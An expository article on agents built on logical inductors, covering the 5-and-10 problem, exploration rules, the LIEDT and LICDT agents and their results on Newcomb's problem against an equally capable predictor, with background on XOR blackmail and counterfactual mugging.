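# How decision-making agents built on logical inductors fare on Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging

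## Logical inductors and the three prediction problems

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions when it is uncertain of their results. Some of its longest-running disputes concern cases where someone has already predicted the agent's choice, and the money at stake depends on that prediction. Philosophers usually imagine a human agent and say little about how the predictor works. A newer line of work models both the agent and the predictor as computer programs. A program's code and input determine what it will do, so its action is a mathematical fact. A program that reasons about its own next action, or another program's, therefore needs a way to represent uncertainty about mathematics.

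*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an algorithm called a logical inductor. The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises those probabilities as it computes for longer. The statements can be about arithmetic, the outputs of programs, or the inductor's own probabilities.

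### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens by asking the reader for a very distant digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit, so the reader needs no further observations, but the calculation is out of reach. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Somebody who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see. That uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. Or they may know everything about the set-up, including that the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have done the calculation. They can remove that uncertainty by thinking alone.

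Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the second case. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. A true mathematical statement follows from any other, so φ follows from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. An agent that follows these laws exactly must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before it has calculated any digits of π.

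The usual argument for the laws is that an agent who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. That standard is too strict for mathematical statements. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker needs only one mathematical fact the agent lacks to build a Dutch book against it. They keep the betting test but limit the bookmaker's computing power.

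### The market, the traders and the criterion

The inductor works as a market that trades shares in statements. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The inductor's probability for φ after n steps of reasoning, P_n(φ), is the price at which anyone may buy or sell that share on "day" n. If P_n(φ) = 0.75, a share costs 75 cents.

The deductive process supplies the market with true sentences. It is a growing series of finite sets of sentences D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 and so on. In the standard example, D_n is every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The process is slow, and a good inductor should set high prices on sentences before the process proves them and low prices on sentences before the process refutes them.

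A trader is a program that takes the day n and the price history and outputs an order to buy some shares and sell others. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Their orders must also depend continuously on prices, so that a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. Logical inductors need this continuity to handle self-reference.

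Garrabrant and colleagues determine whether a trader exploits the market by valuing its holdings in every "world" still open on each day n. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything in D_n. The trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days and all open worlds, are bounded below but not above. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence on some day t, the trader could in principle lose everything it has spent, which is at most 50 cents times t. After that day, every share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

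A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, meaning that no such trader can make unlimited profit from a limited risk. A trader may still make some money against it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey written to interest mathematicians in the field, states the criterion in the same terms. It gives the claim that an opposing program will cooperate in a game as an example of a sentence for the market.

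Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a logical inductor that a computer can in principle run. Their construction gives each efficient trader a budget and adds a few more traders each day to a single "trading firm". It then searches for prices at which the firm's orders can gain almost nothing in any world. Because the orders respond continuously to prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

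Decisions need two further quantities, and both come from prices. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled payoff, the expected value on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

The probability of φ given ψ is the usual ratio P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ), capped at 1. When P_n(ψ) is zero the ratio is undefined, and Garrabrant and colleagues set it to 1 because that makes their theorems easier to state. This convention is harmless in pure mathematics, but an agent can't use it to work out what it would gain from an action it is certain not to take. That is one reason agents built on inductors sometimes explore.

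### What a logical inductor learns

The analysis of the decision problems relies mainly on three properties of logical inductors. Each concerns a sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … that a program can write out quickly, no matter how long it would take to determine whether they are true.

**Frequencies.** Let φ_n be the sentence "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that by day n nobody could have computed the digit. If the digits are as patternless as they seem, P_n(φ_n) tends to 10%. The general theorem asks for a sequence that is pseudorandom with frequency p. This means that no efficient rule, even one that consults the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the long-run share of true sentences differs from p. For any such sequence,

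P_n(φ_n) − p → 0 as n grows.

As elsewhere in the theory, the reason is that an efficient trader could keep betting on the difference if the price stayed well away from p. The same theorem gives a price near 50% for "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is even", so a distant digit can temporarily stand in for a fair coin. The price of each such sentence eventually goes to 0 or 1, as the inductor gains the resources to settle it.

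**Knowledge of its own probabilities.** Sentences about P_n are sentences like any other, and the inductor prices them correctly on the day itself. Take bounds a_n and b_n that an efficient program can compute, continuously, from the prices, and margins δ_n > 0 that shrink to zero. Then there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that

- if P_n(φ_n) lies between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n;
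- if P_n(φ_n) lies outside the range from a_n − δ_n to b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

So the inductor's beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate, except in a narrow range around the boundary, where the theorem guarantees nothing. An agent can end up in that range if its action depends on whether some probability is just above or just below a threshold.

**Resistance to paradox.** Choose a number p between 0 and 1, and let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p:

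χ_n ↔ (P_n(χ_n) < p).

In classical logic, a self-denying sentence of this sort (a relative of "this sentence is false") causes a contradiction. The inductor instead gives it a stable price, with P_n(χ_n) → p. Suppose the price fell below p by some fixed margin on infinitely many days. On each of those days the sentence would be true, and provable once the price was recorded, so a trader who bought at that price would collect a dollar every time. If the price rose above p by a fixed margin, the sentence would be false and a trader would profit by selling. The price therefore settles so close to p that no efficient trader can determine which side it is on. With p = 0.8, the proportion of true sentences in the sequence keeps returning to about 80%.

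Continuity is needed here because a trader allowed to buy at any price under 80 cents and sell at any price from 80 cents up would leave no price at which the market could settle. Sentences like χ_n can also arise from an agent's own decisions, as "the agent takes this action" does when the agent takes the action only if its inductor assigns it a low probability.

These theorems describe limits as n grows, so they imply nothing about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. A result about an agent built on an inductor therefore normally concerns a series of similar problems, one for each n, and describes what the agent does once n is large enough. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. The inductor does not choose actions, so the agent also needs a decision theory.

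### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two best-known candidates both tell the agent to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and they differ over which expectation to take. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives the definitions in current notation. With A for the action and U for the payoff, an evidential agent chooses the action a that maximises

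E(U | A = a),

the payoff to expect on learning that the action is a. A causal agent maximises

E(U(a)),

where U(a) is the payoff that would result if something from outside set the action to a and left alone everything that the action does not cause.

Sjölander's running example is the smoking lesion. A genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so smokers get more cancer even though, in the usual version, smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent who reasons from that correlation alone gives up a harmless pleasure, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. A causal agent smokes, because smoking doesn't affect whether the lesion is present. Defenders of the evidential theory reply with the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", arguing that someone who has noticed their own urge to smoke already has the bad news, so lighting the cigarette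 adds nothing to it. This defence is harder to make when the problem includes a predictor.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. In the version given in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), a predictor examines a participant and then sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expects the participant to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects them to take both. The contents are already fixed when the participant chooses, and the participant has ample time to think.

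Near-perfect prediction is not essential. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the participant makes. An evidential agent compares

- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and takes one box whenever R is above 0.5005. At 90% accuracy the comparison is $900,000 against $101,000. A causal agent starts from some probability q that the million is already in the box. The choice cannot change q, so the comparison is q × $1,000,000 against q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, and the agent takes both boxes whatever q may be.

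Neal remarks that fifty-seven years of argument have not settled who is right, and Sjölander also reports no consensus. Neal sides with the causal agent when the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns, a case that could actually be staged. Neal thinks a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is itself conscious, participants cannot tell whether they are the original or the copy whose choice determines what goes in the box, so even a causal agent has reason to take one box. Neal treats this second case as far-fetched for human participants, but it is much less far-fetched for a program, because another program can run the same code.

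Neal also states that, given the action chosen, nothing else the participant knows should change the probability that the prediction is correct. Most statements of the problem leave this condition implicit. An agent that knows when it is exploring can violate it if the predictor cannot foresee when the agent will explore.

### XOR blackmail

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, and *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both discuss XOR blackmail. In the usual version, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, predicts how she would respond to a certain letter, and sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay the predictor $1,000, or the house has termites and she will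 not pay. ("XOR" means "exclusive or": one or the other, but not both.) The letter explains all this. If the predictor makes no mistakes, there are four cases.

| | Agent who pays on receiving the letter | Agent who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000,000 |

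Suppose the letter has arrived. An evidential agent reasons that if she pays, the house is sound and she loses $1,000, while if she refuses, the house has termites and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. A causal agent assigns some probability q to termites, which paying does not change. She expects to lose q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she pays and q × $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she refuses.

The evidential agent can argue for paying on the grounds that the letter rules out two of the four cases, and she would much rather be in the remaining case where she pays. But her choice affects only whether the letter comes, not whether she has termites. If termites have probability p before any letter arrives, agents who pay lose (1 − p) × $1,000 more on average than agents who refuse, and their houses are just as likely to have termites. Anyone who judges the choice from before the letter will therefore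 favour refusal. The dispute is over whether an agent who has already received the letter should still judge the choice that way.

An older version, the "Evidential Blackmail" problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), shows the same weakness. The agent is an AI stock trader that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The blackmailer is a researcher who is known for honesty and has the agent's source code.

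The tickle defence does not help here. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, the evidential agent pays even with perfect knowledge of herself. She also pays if she already knows that she will, so letting her reconsider after learning her decision does not change the outcome. She avoids paying only if her probability of paying is exactly zero, and then the expected payoff of paying is undefined. This is a serious objection to textbook evidential decision theory, but it depends on the agent's conditional expectations, which an agent built on a logical inductor has to learn from cases it has met.

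Under functional decision theory, which Soares and Yudkowsky propose, the agent also refuses. It chooses whichever output of its decision procedure would be best, given that the predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure.

### Counterfactual mugging

The third problem comes from the forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). A commenter there credits a philosopher named Korff with inventing it independently. Omega, a predictor whose word the agent has every reason to trust, has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and now asks the agent for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss and will never meet Omega again.

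Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings nothing back. Textbook evidential and causal agents both refuse, because both start from what they now know. They know that the coin landed tails, and on tails there is no prize for the payment either to cause or to be evidence of. An agent warned in advance could have bound itself, for instance by a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it failed to pay, but Nesov's story leaves no time for that. The agent who pays anyway is updateless: it follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin fell.

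Commenters on the post soon asked why this predictor should get special treatment. One invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the two were equally likely to appear, a policy of paying would lose its advantage. Another commenter, using a prize ten times the payment, calculated that paying remains the better policy as long as the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31%. With Nesov's own amounts, the limit is about 33%. The reply in defense of paying was that the agent has met Omega and has no comparable reason to believe in No-mega. But the best policy still depends on prior probabilities, and an updateless agent needs some way to obtain them.

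Six months later, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega now asks for the $100 if the 10,000th digit of π is even, and would have paid the $10,000 if it were odd. This logical coin looks as fair as a real one to an agent that has not calculated the digit. But an agent can calculate the digit without observing anything, and a logical inductor that runs for long enough will do so.

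A 2012 post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, considered an agent that bets on digits of π as it would on coins. It concluded that if the agent's later choices are to agree with what its earlier self would have wanted, it must keep paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The agent would need a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it never revises for this purpose. The post left open what a formal version of one would look like. One commenter doubted that the problem was well defined. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but if the 10,000th digit of π is even, there is no consistent world in which it is odd. Omega's promise about what would have happened in that case therefore has no obvious meaning.

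## How a logical inductor is turned into a decision-maker

A logical inductor assigns probabilities, and a separate program must use them to choose an action. The obvious program uses the inductor to estimate the expected payoff conditional on each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that such a program can go wrong on even a decision as simple as choosing between payoffs of 5 and 10.

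### The naive agent

The agent A_n runs the inductor for n steps and outputs either 5 or 10. Its payoff is U_n = A_n/10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. It follows this rule:

- take the 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10);
- take the 10 otherwise.

The conditional expectations come from the usual formula for E_n, with conditional prices in place of plain ones.

With some logical inductors, the agent takes the 10 once n is large enough, as one would hope, but Garrabrant describes one with which it settles on the 5 forever.

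In this inductor, one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to keep the expected payoff of taking the 5 at about 0.5 and the expected payoff of taking the 10 at about 0. The agent compares these expected payoffs and takes the 5.

The trader can keep doing this without losing money because of how conditional bets work. To bet against φ on condition ψ, a trader sells one share of "φ and ψ" and buys r shares of ψ, where r = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ) is the conditional price. The sale brings in exactly what the purchase costs. If ψ is false, all the shares are worthless and the bet is void. If ψ is true, the trader collects r dollars and owes a dollar if φ is also true. Here ψ is "A_n = 10", which is false every time. The trader's bets about the 5 are accurate, so it loses nothing on those either and keeps the same money for the next round. Traders with better estimates can't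 profit by correcting the price, since their own bets on the 10 are void too. The market therefore meets the logical induction criterion even though one of its conditional expectations stays badly wrong.

(The argument assumes that the deductive process reports A_n and U_n before the next round. If the reports come more slowly, the same trick works on a thinner series of rounds.)

Garrabrant and colleagues do prove that a logical inductor conditioned on a sentence is again a logical inductor, for the theory with that sentence added. But once the agent takes the 5, "A_n = 10" is refutable, and adding it makes the theory inconsistent. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the probabilities conditional on taking the 10, which the agent needs to compare its options. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues list beliefs about such "counterpossibilities" among the matters they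 leave unclear.

In the talk *What Would I Do*, Garrabrant (2020) gives a second version, in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. If the inductor puts the chance of winning after a left turn near zero, the agent keeps going right and never learns that left always wins. David Manheim, in the audience, compared the agent to a robot in Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* that won't cross an empty street because it has never crossed one and so doesn't know whether it would be hit.

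### Is the failure an artefact?

An older kind of agent has the same problem. It searches for proofs of statements like "if I take action a, the payoff is u", and takes the action with the best proven payoff. In logic, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true whenever A is not 10. An agent that found a proof of this statement first would take the 5, and taking the 5 would make the statement true. Researchers call such statements spurious counterfactuals. The standard remedy is the "chicken rule", under which the agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. If the agent's axioms are consistent, it never finds such a proof.

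In the comments on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it pointed out that idealised agents with access to a halting oracle can do without the chicken rule, which suggested that the 5-and-10 failure comes from approximating such an agent with limited computing power. Sam Eisenstat agreed that proofs can solve this particular example. The definition U_n = A_n/10 makes "if A_n = 10 then U_n = 1" trivial to prove. If the inductor gives every proved sentence probability 1 and keeps its prices consistent with "and", "or" and "not", the rich trader cannot create a positive price for "A_n = 10 and U_n < 1", however much money it has.

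Eisenstat saw the 5 and 10 problem as only an illustration. The agents are meant for problems where they can't prove what an action will lead to and have to generalise from experience. Eisenstat expected those problems to need new ideas.

Another commenter, William_S, asked whether an enormously rich trader represents the basic difficulty or is just one way for things to go wrong, and suggested funding traders who would keep the probability of every action above ε, so that the bad trader would lose its money. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of inductors are too hard to follow closely, so researchers often fall back on something like worst-case analysis. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question. The proposed subsidy would not help, because a trader loses nothing on a void bet, however likely its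 condition looked beforehand. For the bad trader to lose money, the agent has to actually take the action sometimes.

The example therefore rules out any general guarantee that the naive agent takes the 10. It doesn't show how often an inductor with a more ordinary spread of wealth would get stuck.

### Two rules for exploring

Garrabrant's fix is exploration, a rule that forces the agent to take each action on rare occasions, however bad it looks. Taking the action settles the bets on it.

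Because these agents are deterministic programs, they can't toss a coin to choose the occasions and get their unpredictability from the inductor instead. *What Would I Do* gives the simplest case, a program that goes left if P_n(A_n = left) is below 1/2 and goes right otherwise. Any prediction that favours one direction makes the program go the other way, so the inductor can do no better than a probability near 1/2.

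One exploration rule uses a sentence S_n that is true exactly when its own price is below ε:

S_n ↔ (P_n(S_n) < ε).

If S_n is true, the agent explores by taking the action a with the lowest P_n(A_n = a | S_n), which is the action it least expects to take when exploring.

S_n is the self-denying sentence χ_n from the paradox-resistance theorem, with ε in place of p, so its price tends to ε. If ε = 1%, the price gets very close to 1% and is below 1% in roughly one round in a hundred.

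Suppose an efficient program could pick out a series of rounds on which S_n was true noticeably more often than a fraction ε of the time. A trader could use the program to buy S_n on those rounds for about ε and make unlimited money, which the criterion forbids. An efficient predictor can therefore do little better than to give exploration a probability of ε every time. A predictor with enough computing power to work out P_n(S_n) precisely can tell whether exploration will happen by checking whether the price is below ε.

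Exploration is less regular than it would be if coin flips decided it. The proportion of rounds on which S_n is true keeps returning to ε but need not settle there. According to a reply in the discussion of *What Would I Do*, the left-or-right program might go left many times in a row and still be unpredictable, and exploration can cluster in a similar way.

Taking the least expected action spreads the exploration evenly. Write |A| for the number of available actions. The probabilities P_n(A_n = a | S_n) add up to about 1, so if they were unequal, the lowest would be below 1/|A|. But that is the action the agent takes whenever it explores. A trader could buy it cheaply, on condition that the agent explores, and win each time the condition held. Trading of this kind pushes all the conditional probabilities towards 1/|A|. Each action then has a probability of at least

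ε × (1/|A|) = ε/|A|,

and in the long run the agent takes it at least that often, in the same sense of a proportion that keeps returning. With two actions and ε = 1%, that means at least one round in 200.

The rule in Garrabrant's post does without S_n and tells the agent to take any action whose probability has fallen below ε. The repaired agent for 5 and 10 goes through four steps and stops at the first that applies:

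1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the 5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the 10.
3. If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take the 5.
4. Otherwise, take the 10.

With two actions, this agent does the opposite of what it expects whenever it is more than 1 − ε sure what it will do. This type of exploration is called p-chicken, after the chicken rule. Unlike the chicken rule, it does sometimes make the agent take the unwanted action.

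The threshold rule forces only actions that the agent neglects. Under the S_n rule, the agent also explores by taking its favourite action, so it learns what happens when it takes that action regardless of its preferences. That evidence matters for the causal agent below.

### The repaired agent on 5 and 10

If the rich trader returns to the market, it again keeps the expected payoff of taking the 10 near 0, so the agent prefers the 5. As the inductor learns this, P_n(A_n = 10) falls. When it drops below ε, the second step makes the agent take the 10, and the payoff is 1. The trader had bet that the payoff would be about 0, so it loses nearly a dollar on each contract.

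The trader could try to prevent this by buying shares in "A_n = 10" to keep their price just above ε, but the agent would then take the 5 and the shares would be worthless. If ε is constant, the trader loses at least ε per share in every round. The trader therefore eventually runs out of money whether or not it buys these shares, and the expected payoff of the 10 rises to about 1.

From then on the agent prefers the 10 and takes the 5 only when the first step forces it to. "A_n = 5" is now true exactly when its own price is below ε, so it behaves just as S_n does. Garrabrant's formal result is that the lower density of rounds on which the agent takes the 5 is at most ε, meaning that the running proportion keeps coming back down to ε or less. If the proportion does settle at ε, the average payoff is

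(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 0.5 = 1 − ε/2,

or 0.995 when ε is 1%.

Comparing expected payoffs is not the only way to use the inductor. The last program in *What Would I Do* asks what it probably did, given that it won, and then acts with those probabilities. Take the game in which left always wins and right wins half the time, and let q be the current probability of left. The probability of left given a win is

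q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q / (1 + q),

which is larger than q unless q is 0 or 1. Starting from 1/2, the program would move to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. It approaches "always left" gradually, but it too needs exploration, since at q = 0 it would stay at 0.

### LIEDT and LICDT

The agents in the rest of the analysis share the S_n rule for exploring. On all other rounds they choose as follows:

- LIEDT takes the action a that maximises E_n(U_n | A_n = a).
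- LICDT takes the action a that maximises E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n).

The names combine "logical inductor" with the usual abbreviations for evidential and causal decision theory. Exploration keeps the probability of each condition above zero, so both expectations are always defined.

LIEDT is the standard evidential rule applied with the inductor's expectations. The causal rule is harder to translate because it requires E(U(a)), the expected payoff if something from outside set the action to a, which the inductor does not directly estimate. LICDT substitutes exploration for this outside interference. When the agent explores, a rule whose timing is hard to foresee determines its action, so the action should be uncorrelated with anything else in the situation, much as in a randomised controlled trial.

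In the smoking lesion case, people with the lesion are more likely to choose to smoke. If researchers looked only at people who had smoked, or not smoked, because a rule of this sort told them to, the lesion would be equally common in both groups, and the researchers would correctly find smoking harmless. The added condition was meant to remove this kind of correlation in problems with predictors too. An evidential agent in a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy may cooperate because its cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates. Cooperation caused by S_n is not evidence of this, provided the copy cannot foresee it.

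The extra condition makes no difference in the 5 and 10 problem. Whenever the payoff depends only on the action taken, and different actions have different payoffs, exploration lets the inductor learn each payoff to any desired accuracy. Both agents then take the best action on every round in which they don't explore. They can choose differently only if the payoff also depends on why the agent took the action, and some environments react to exploration itself.

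Estimates based on exploration are also slow to become accurate. *Musings on Exploration* (2018), a forum post critical of the whole method, points out that dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the numerator. If ε is 1% and there are two actions, LICDT's condition has a probability of about 0.005. An error of 0.001 in the joint price then becomes an error of 0.2 in the conditional price. The error vanishes as n grows, but this takes longer when ε is smaller.

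### A series of separate problems

All of this assumes a series of decisions. For each n there is an agent A_n and a payoff U_n, and the inductor becomes more capable as n increases. The problems are similar, but gains and losses don't carry over from one round to the next, and the agent tries to do well only in the current round.

The deductive process reports how earlier rounds went, so an agent can learn about an action it has never taken from simpler agents with the same design. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* stressed that most useful exploration happens this way, and that it lets an agent handle a choice it faces only once. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 choosing between 5 and 10, and see what each choice yields. Each agent has a small chance of ruining itself by exploring, but few will. The post's author replied that the rule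 still requires endless exploration, so learning from others does not make any agent explore less.

The deductive process also supplies everything the agent observes. If a letter arrives or a coin lands tails, the inductor has that fact before the agent computes any expectations. LIEDT and LICDT therefore choose using everything they know, and neither can select a rule by how good it would have looked before the observation, as agents that use policy selection do. They treat mathematical facts the same way. Once the inductor has worked out a digit of π, the agent computes its expectations with that digit as known.

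### The danger of forced exploration

Garrabrant described an obvious problem, which is that exploration might be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. Suppose ε is 1% and one of ten actions would destroy the agent. The S_n rule makes the agent take that action about once in 1,000 rounds. If the agent explored at random, independently in each round, it would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

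*Musings on Exploration* concludes that endless exploration guarantees catastrophe in any environment with irreversible traps. Its examples of actions nobody should explore include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying an aircraft downward when it is near the ground. The series-of-problems setting hides this danger, because a disaster in one round affects only that round's payoff. After the 2020 talk, audience member Ben Pace told Garrabrant that adding an exploration rule just to get accurate beliefs was awful. Garrabrant agreed, but also described exploration as the best tool then available against spurious counterfactuals.

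A natural response is to explore less and less as the round number n grows. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, says the total amount of exploration must still be infinite, so that traders who bet against good actions to keep the agent from trying them lose without limit. If the agent explores with probability 1/2^n in round n, the total is finite, and a rich trader can afford the losses needed to keep the agent from trying those actions.

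Even an exploration rate of 1/n shrinks too fast, although the rates sum to infinity. A reply in the discussion of *What Would I Do* explains why, and the argument carries over to 5 and 10. Consider only rounds 2, 4, 8, 16, …. One trader holds the expected payoff of the 10 at zero on those rounds, and a second holds the price of "A_n = 10" just above 1/n, so the agent never explores on those rounds and never takes the 10. The second trader loses about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … per share, or one dollar in total. The same strategy works against every exploration rate that shrinks to zero and is quick to compute. An agent can avoid the problem by exploring infinitely often on every easily recognised subset of rounds, while the overall share of exploring rounds still goes to zero. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) adds that the obvious way of ensuring this may fail if the agent learns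 only after long delays whether it explored. An agent that explores ever more rarely also still takes the disastrous action eventually.

*Musings on Exploration* proposes exploring for the value of information instead. The agent would try an unfamiliar action only if it believed the action was not a trap and expected the knowledge to bring later gains that outweighed the immediate loss. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans for total future reward, already explores this way. LIEDT and LICDT can't, because they have no later rounds in which to benefit from what they learn. AIXI also has a problem similar to that of the rich trader. If its starting assumptions give enough weight to a world that punishes every departure from some fixed course of action, it never departs from that course and so never discovers its mistake. The post's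 answer is to have the agent defer to a human early on whenever it suspects a trap.

One commenter objected that people use simple exploratory methods because planning for the value of information takes far more computation. Another doubted the post's prediction that a capable agent would delete its own exploration rule, because an agent that understood the rule's purpose might see that it needs the rule to reason about actions it doesn't take.

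In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen instead uses a separate set of beliefs for each possible action. Traders receive a candidate action and predict its consequences, and the agent takes the action with the best predicted outcome. But the market can score only the predictions for the action the agent took. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects the design to suffer from spurious counterfactuals and offers it as a baseline.

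In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) have the agent test hypotheses instead of maximising an inductor's expectations. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of the promises.

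## Newcomb's problem against weak, equal and perfect predictors

In Newcomb's problem the payoff depends on a prediction as well as on the action. An agent that learns by exploring may therefore learn only what each action earns when the predictor did not predict it. Whether this affects the agent's choice depends on how capable the predictor is. Against a predictor exactly as capable as the agent, LIEDT ends up taking both boxes for this reason, even though it follows the evidential rule.

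### A predictor with the agent's own inductor

Write A_n = 1 for taking one box and A_n = 2 for taking both, and let p_n = P_n(A_n = 1). An equal predictor runs the same inductor for the same number of steps, so p_n is also its forecast. It puts a prize of 10 in the opaque box with probability p_n, and the transparent box holds 1. Averaging over whether the prize is there, and subtracting 1 from every outcome (which changes no decision), gives these payoffs:

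- one box: U_n = 10 × p_n − 1
- both boxes: U_n = 10 × p_n.

LIEDT comes to take both boxes, for the following reasons.

1. The inductor knows its own forecast. By the self-knowledge theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductor is almost certain on day n that p_n has the value it actually has. For any fixed margin δ, let η_n be the probability it gives to being wrong about p_n by more than δ. Then η_n shrinks to zero.
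2. Conditioning on an action does not disturb this knowledge. Exploration keeps the probability of each action at about ε/2 or more. Given either action, the probability of an error larger than δ is therefore at most about η_n / (ε/2) = 2η_n/ε. This also shrinks to zero, because ε is constant.
3. Both conditional expectations therefore contain the same term. E_n(U_n | A_n = 1) approaches 10 × p_n − 1, and E_n(U_n | A_n = 2) approaches 10 × p_n.
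4. The difference between them approaches 1 in favour of both boxes, whatever p_n is. Once each estimate is off by less than 1/2, the agent takes both boxes on every round in which it doesn't explore.

LICDT reasons in the same way, except that it also conditions on S_n, the sentence that triggers exploration, so each of its conditions has a probability of about ε/2. The bound in the second step still holds, and the agent again compares 10 × p_n − 1 with 10 × p_n.

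Two-boxing is the textbook answer for a causal agent but not for an evidential one, since the usual evidential argument treats taking one box as evidence that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Here, the agent can read the forecast off its own inductor, so its action can't be evidence about the forecast.

The result is expensive. Once the agent takes both boxes whenever it doesn't explore, it takes one box only on the half of its exploring rounds when exploration picks that action, so p_n falls to about ε/2. A typical round then pays

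10 × ε/2 = 5ε,

or 0.05 when ε is 0.01. An agent that reliably took one box would have p_n close to 1 and collect about 10 − 1 = 9. With the traditional sums of $1 million and $1,000, the same ε leaves an average of $5,000 in the opaque box. The agent goes home with about $6,000 a round, and the reliable one-boxer with nearly $1 million.

Experience doesn't teach the agent to take one box. Suppose it starts out taking one box almost every time and earning about 9. When it occasionally explores by taking both, the forecast p_n is still close to 1, so it earns about 10. It learns that taking both earns more and switches. As the inductor learns of the switch, p_n falls, and the payoffs fall with it. Once p_n is close to 0, the agent earns about 0.05 for taking both boxes and about −0.95 when it explores by taking one. Throughout the decline, it observes that taking both earns 1 more than taking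 one.

With ε at 1%, the agent takes both boxes in about 99.5% of rounds and the forecast gives that a probability of 99.5%, so the equal predictor is right about 99% of the time. Neal rejects this overall rate as the measure of a predictor's skill and requires equal accuracy for people who take one box and people who take two. The equal predictor is right in about 99.5% of the two-boxing rounds but only 0.5% of the one-boxing rounds. In general, its accuracy is 1 − p_n in two-boxing rounds and p_n in one-boxing rounds. These rates add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.55, the level above which the evidential argument favours one box at these stakes.

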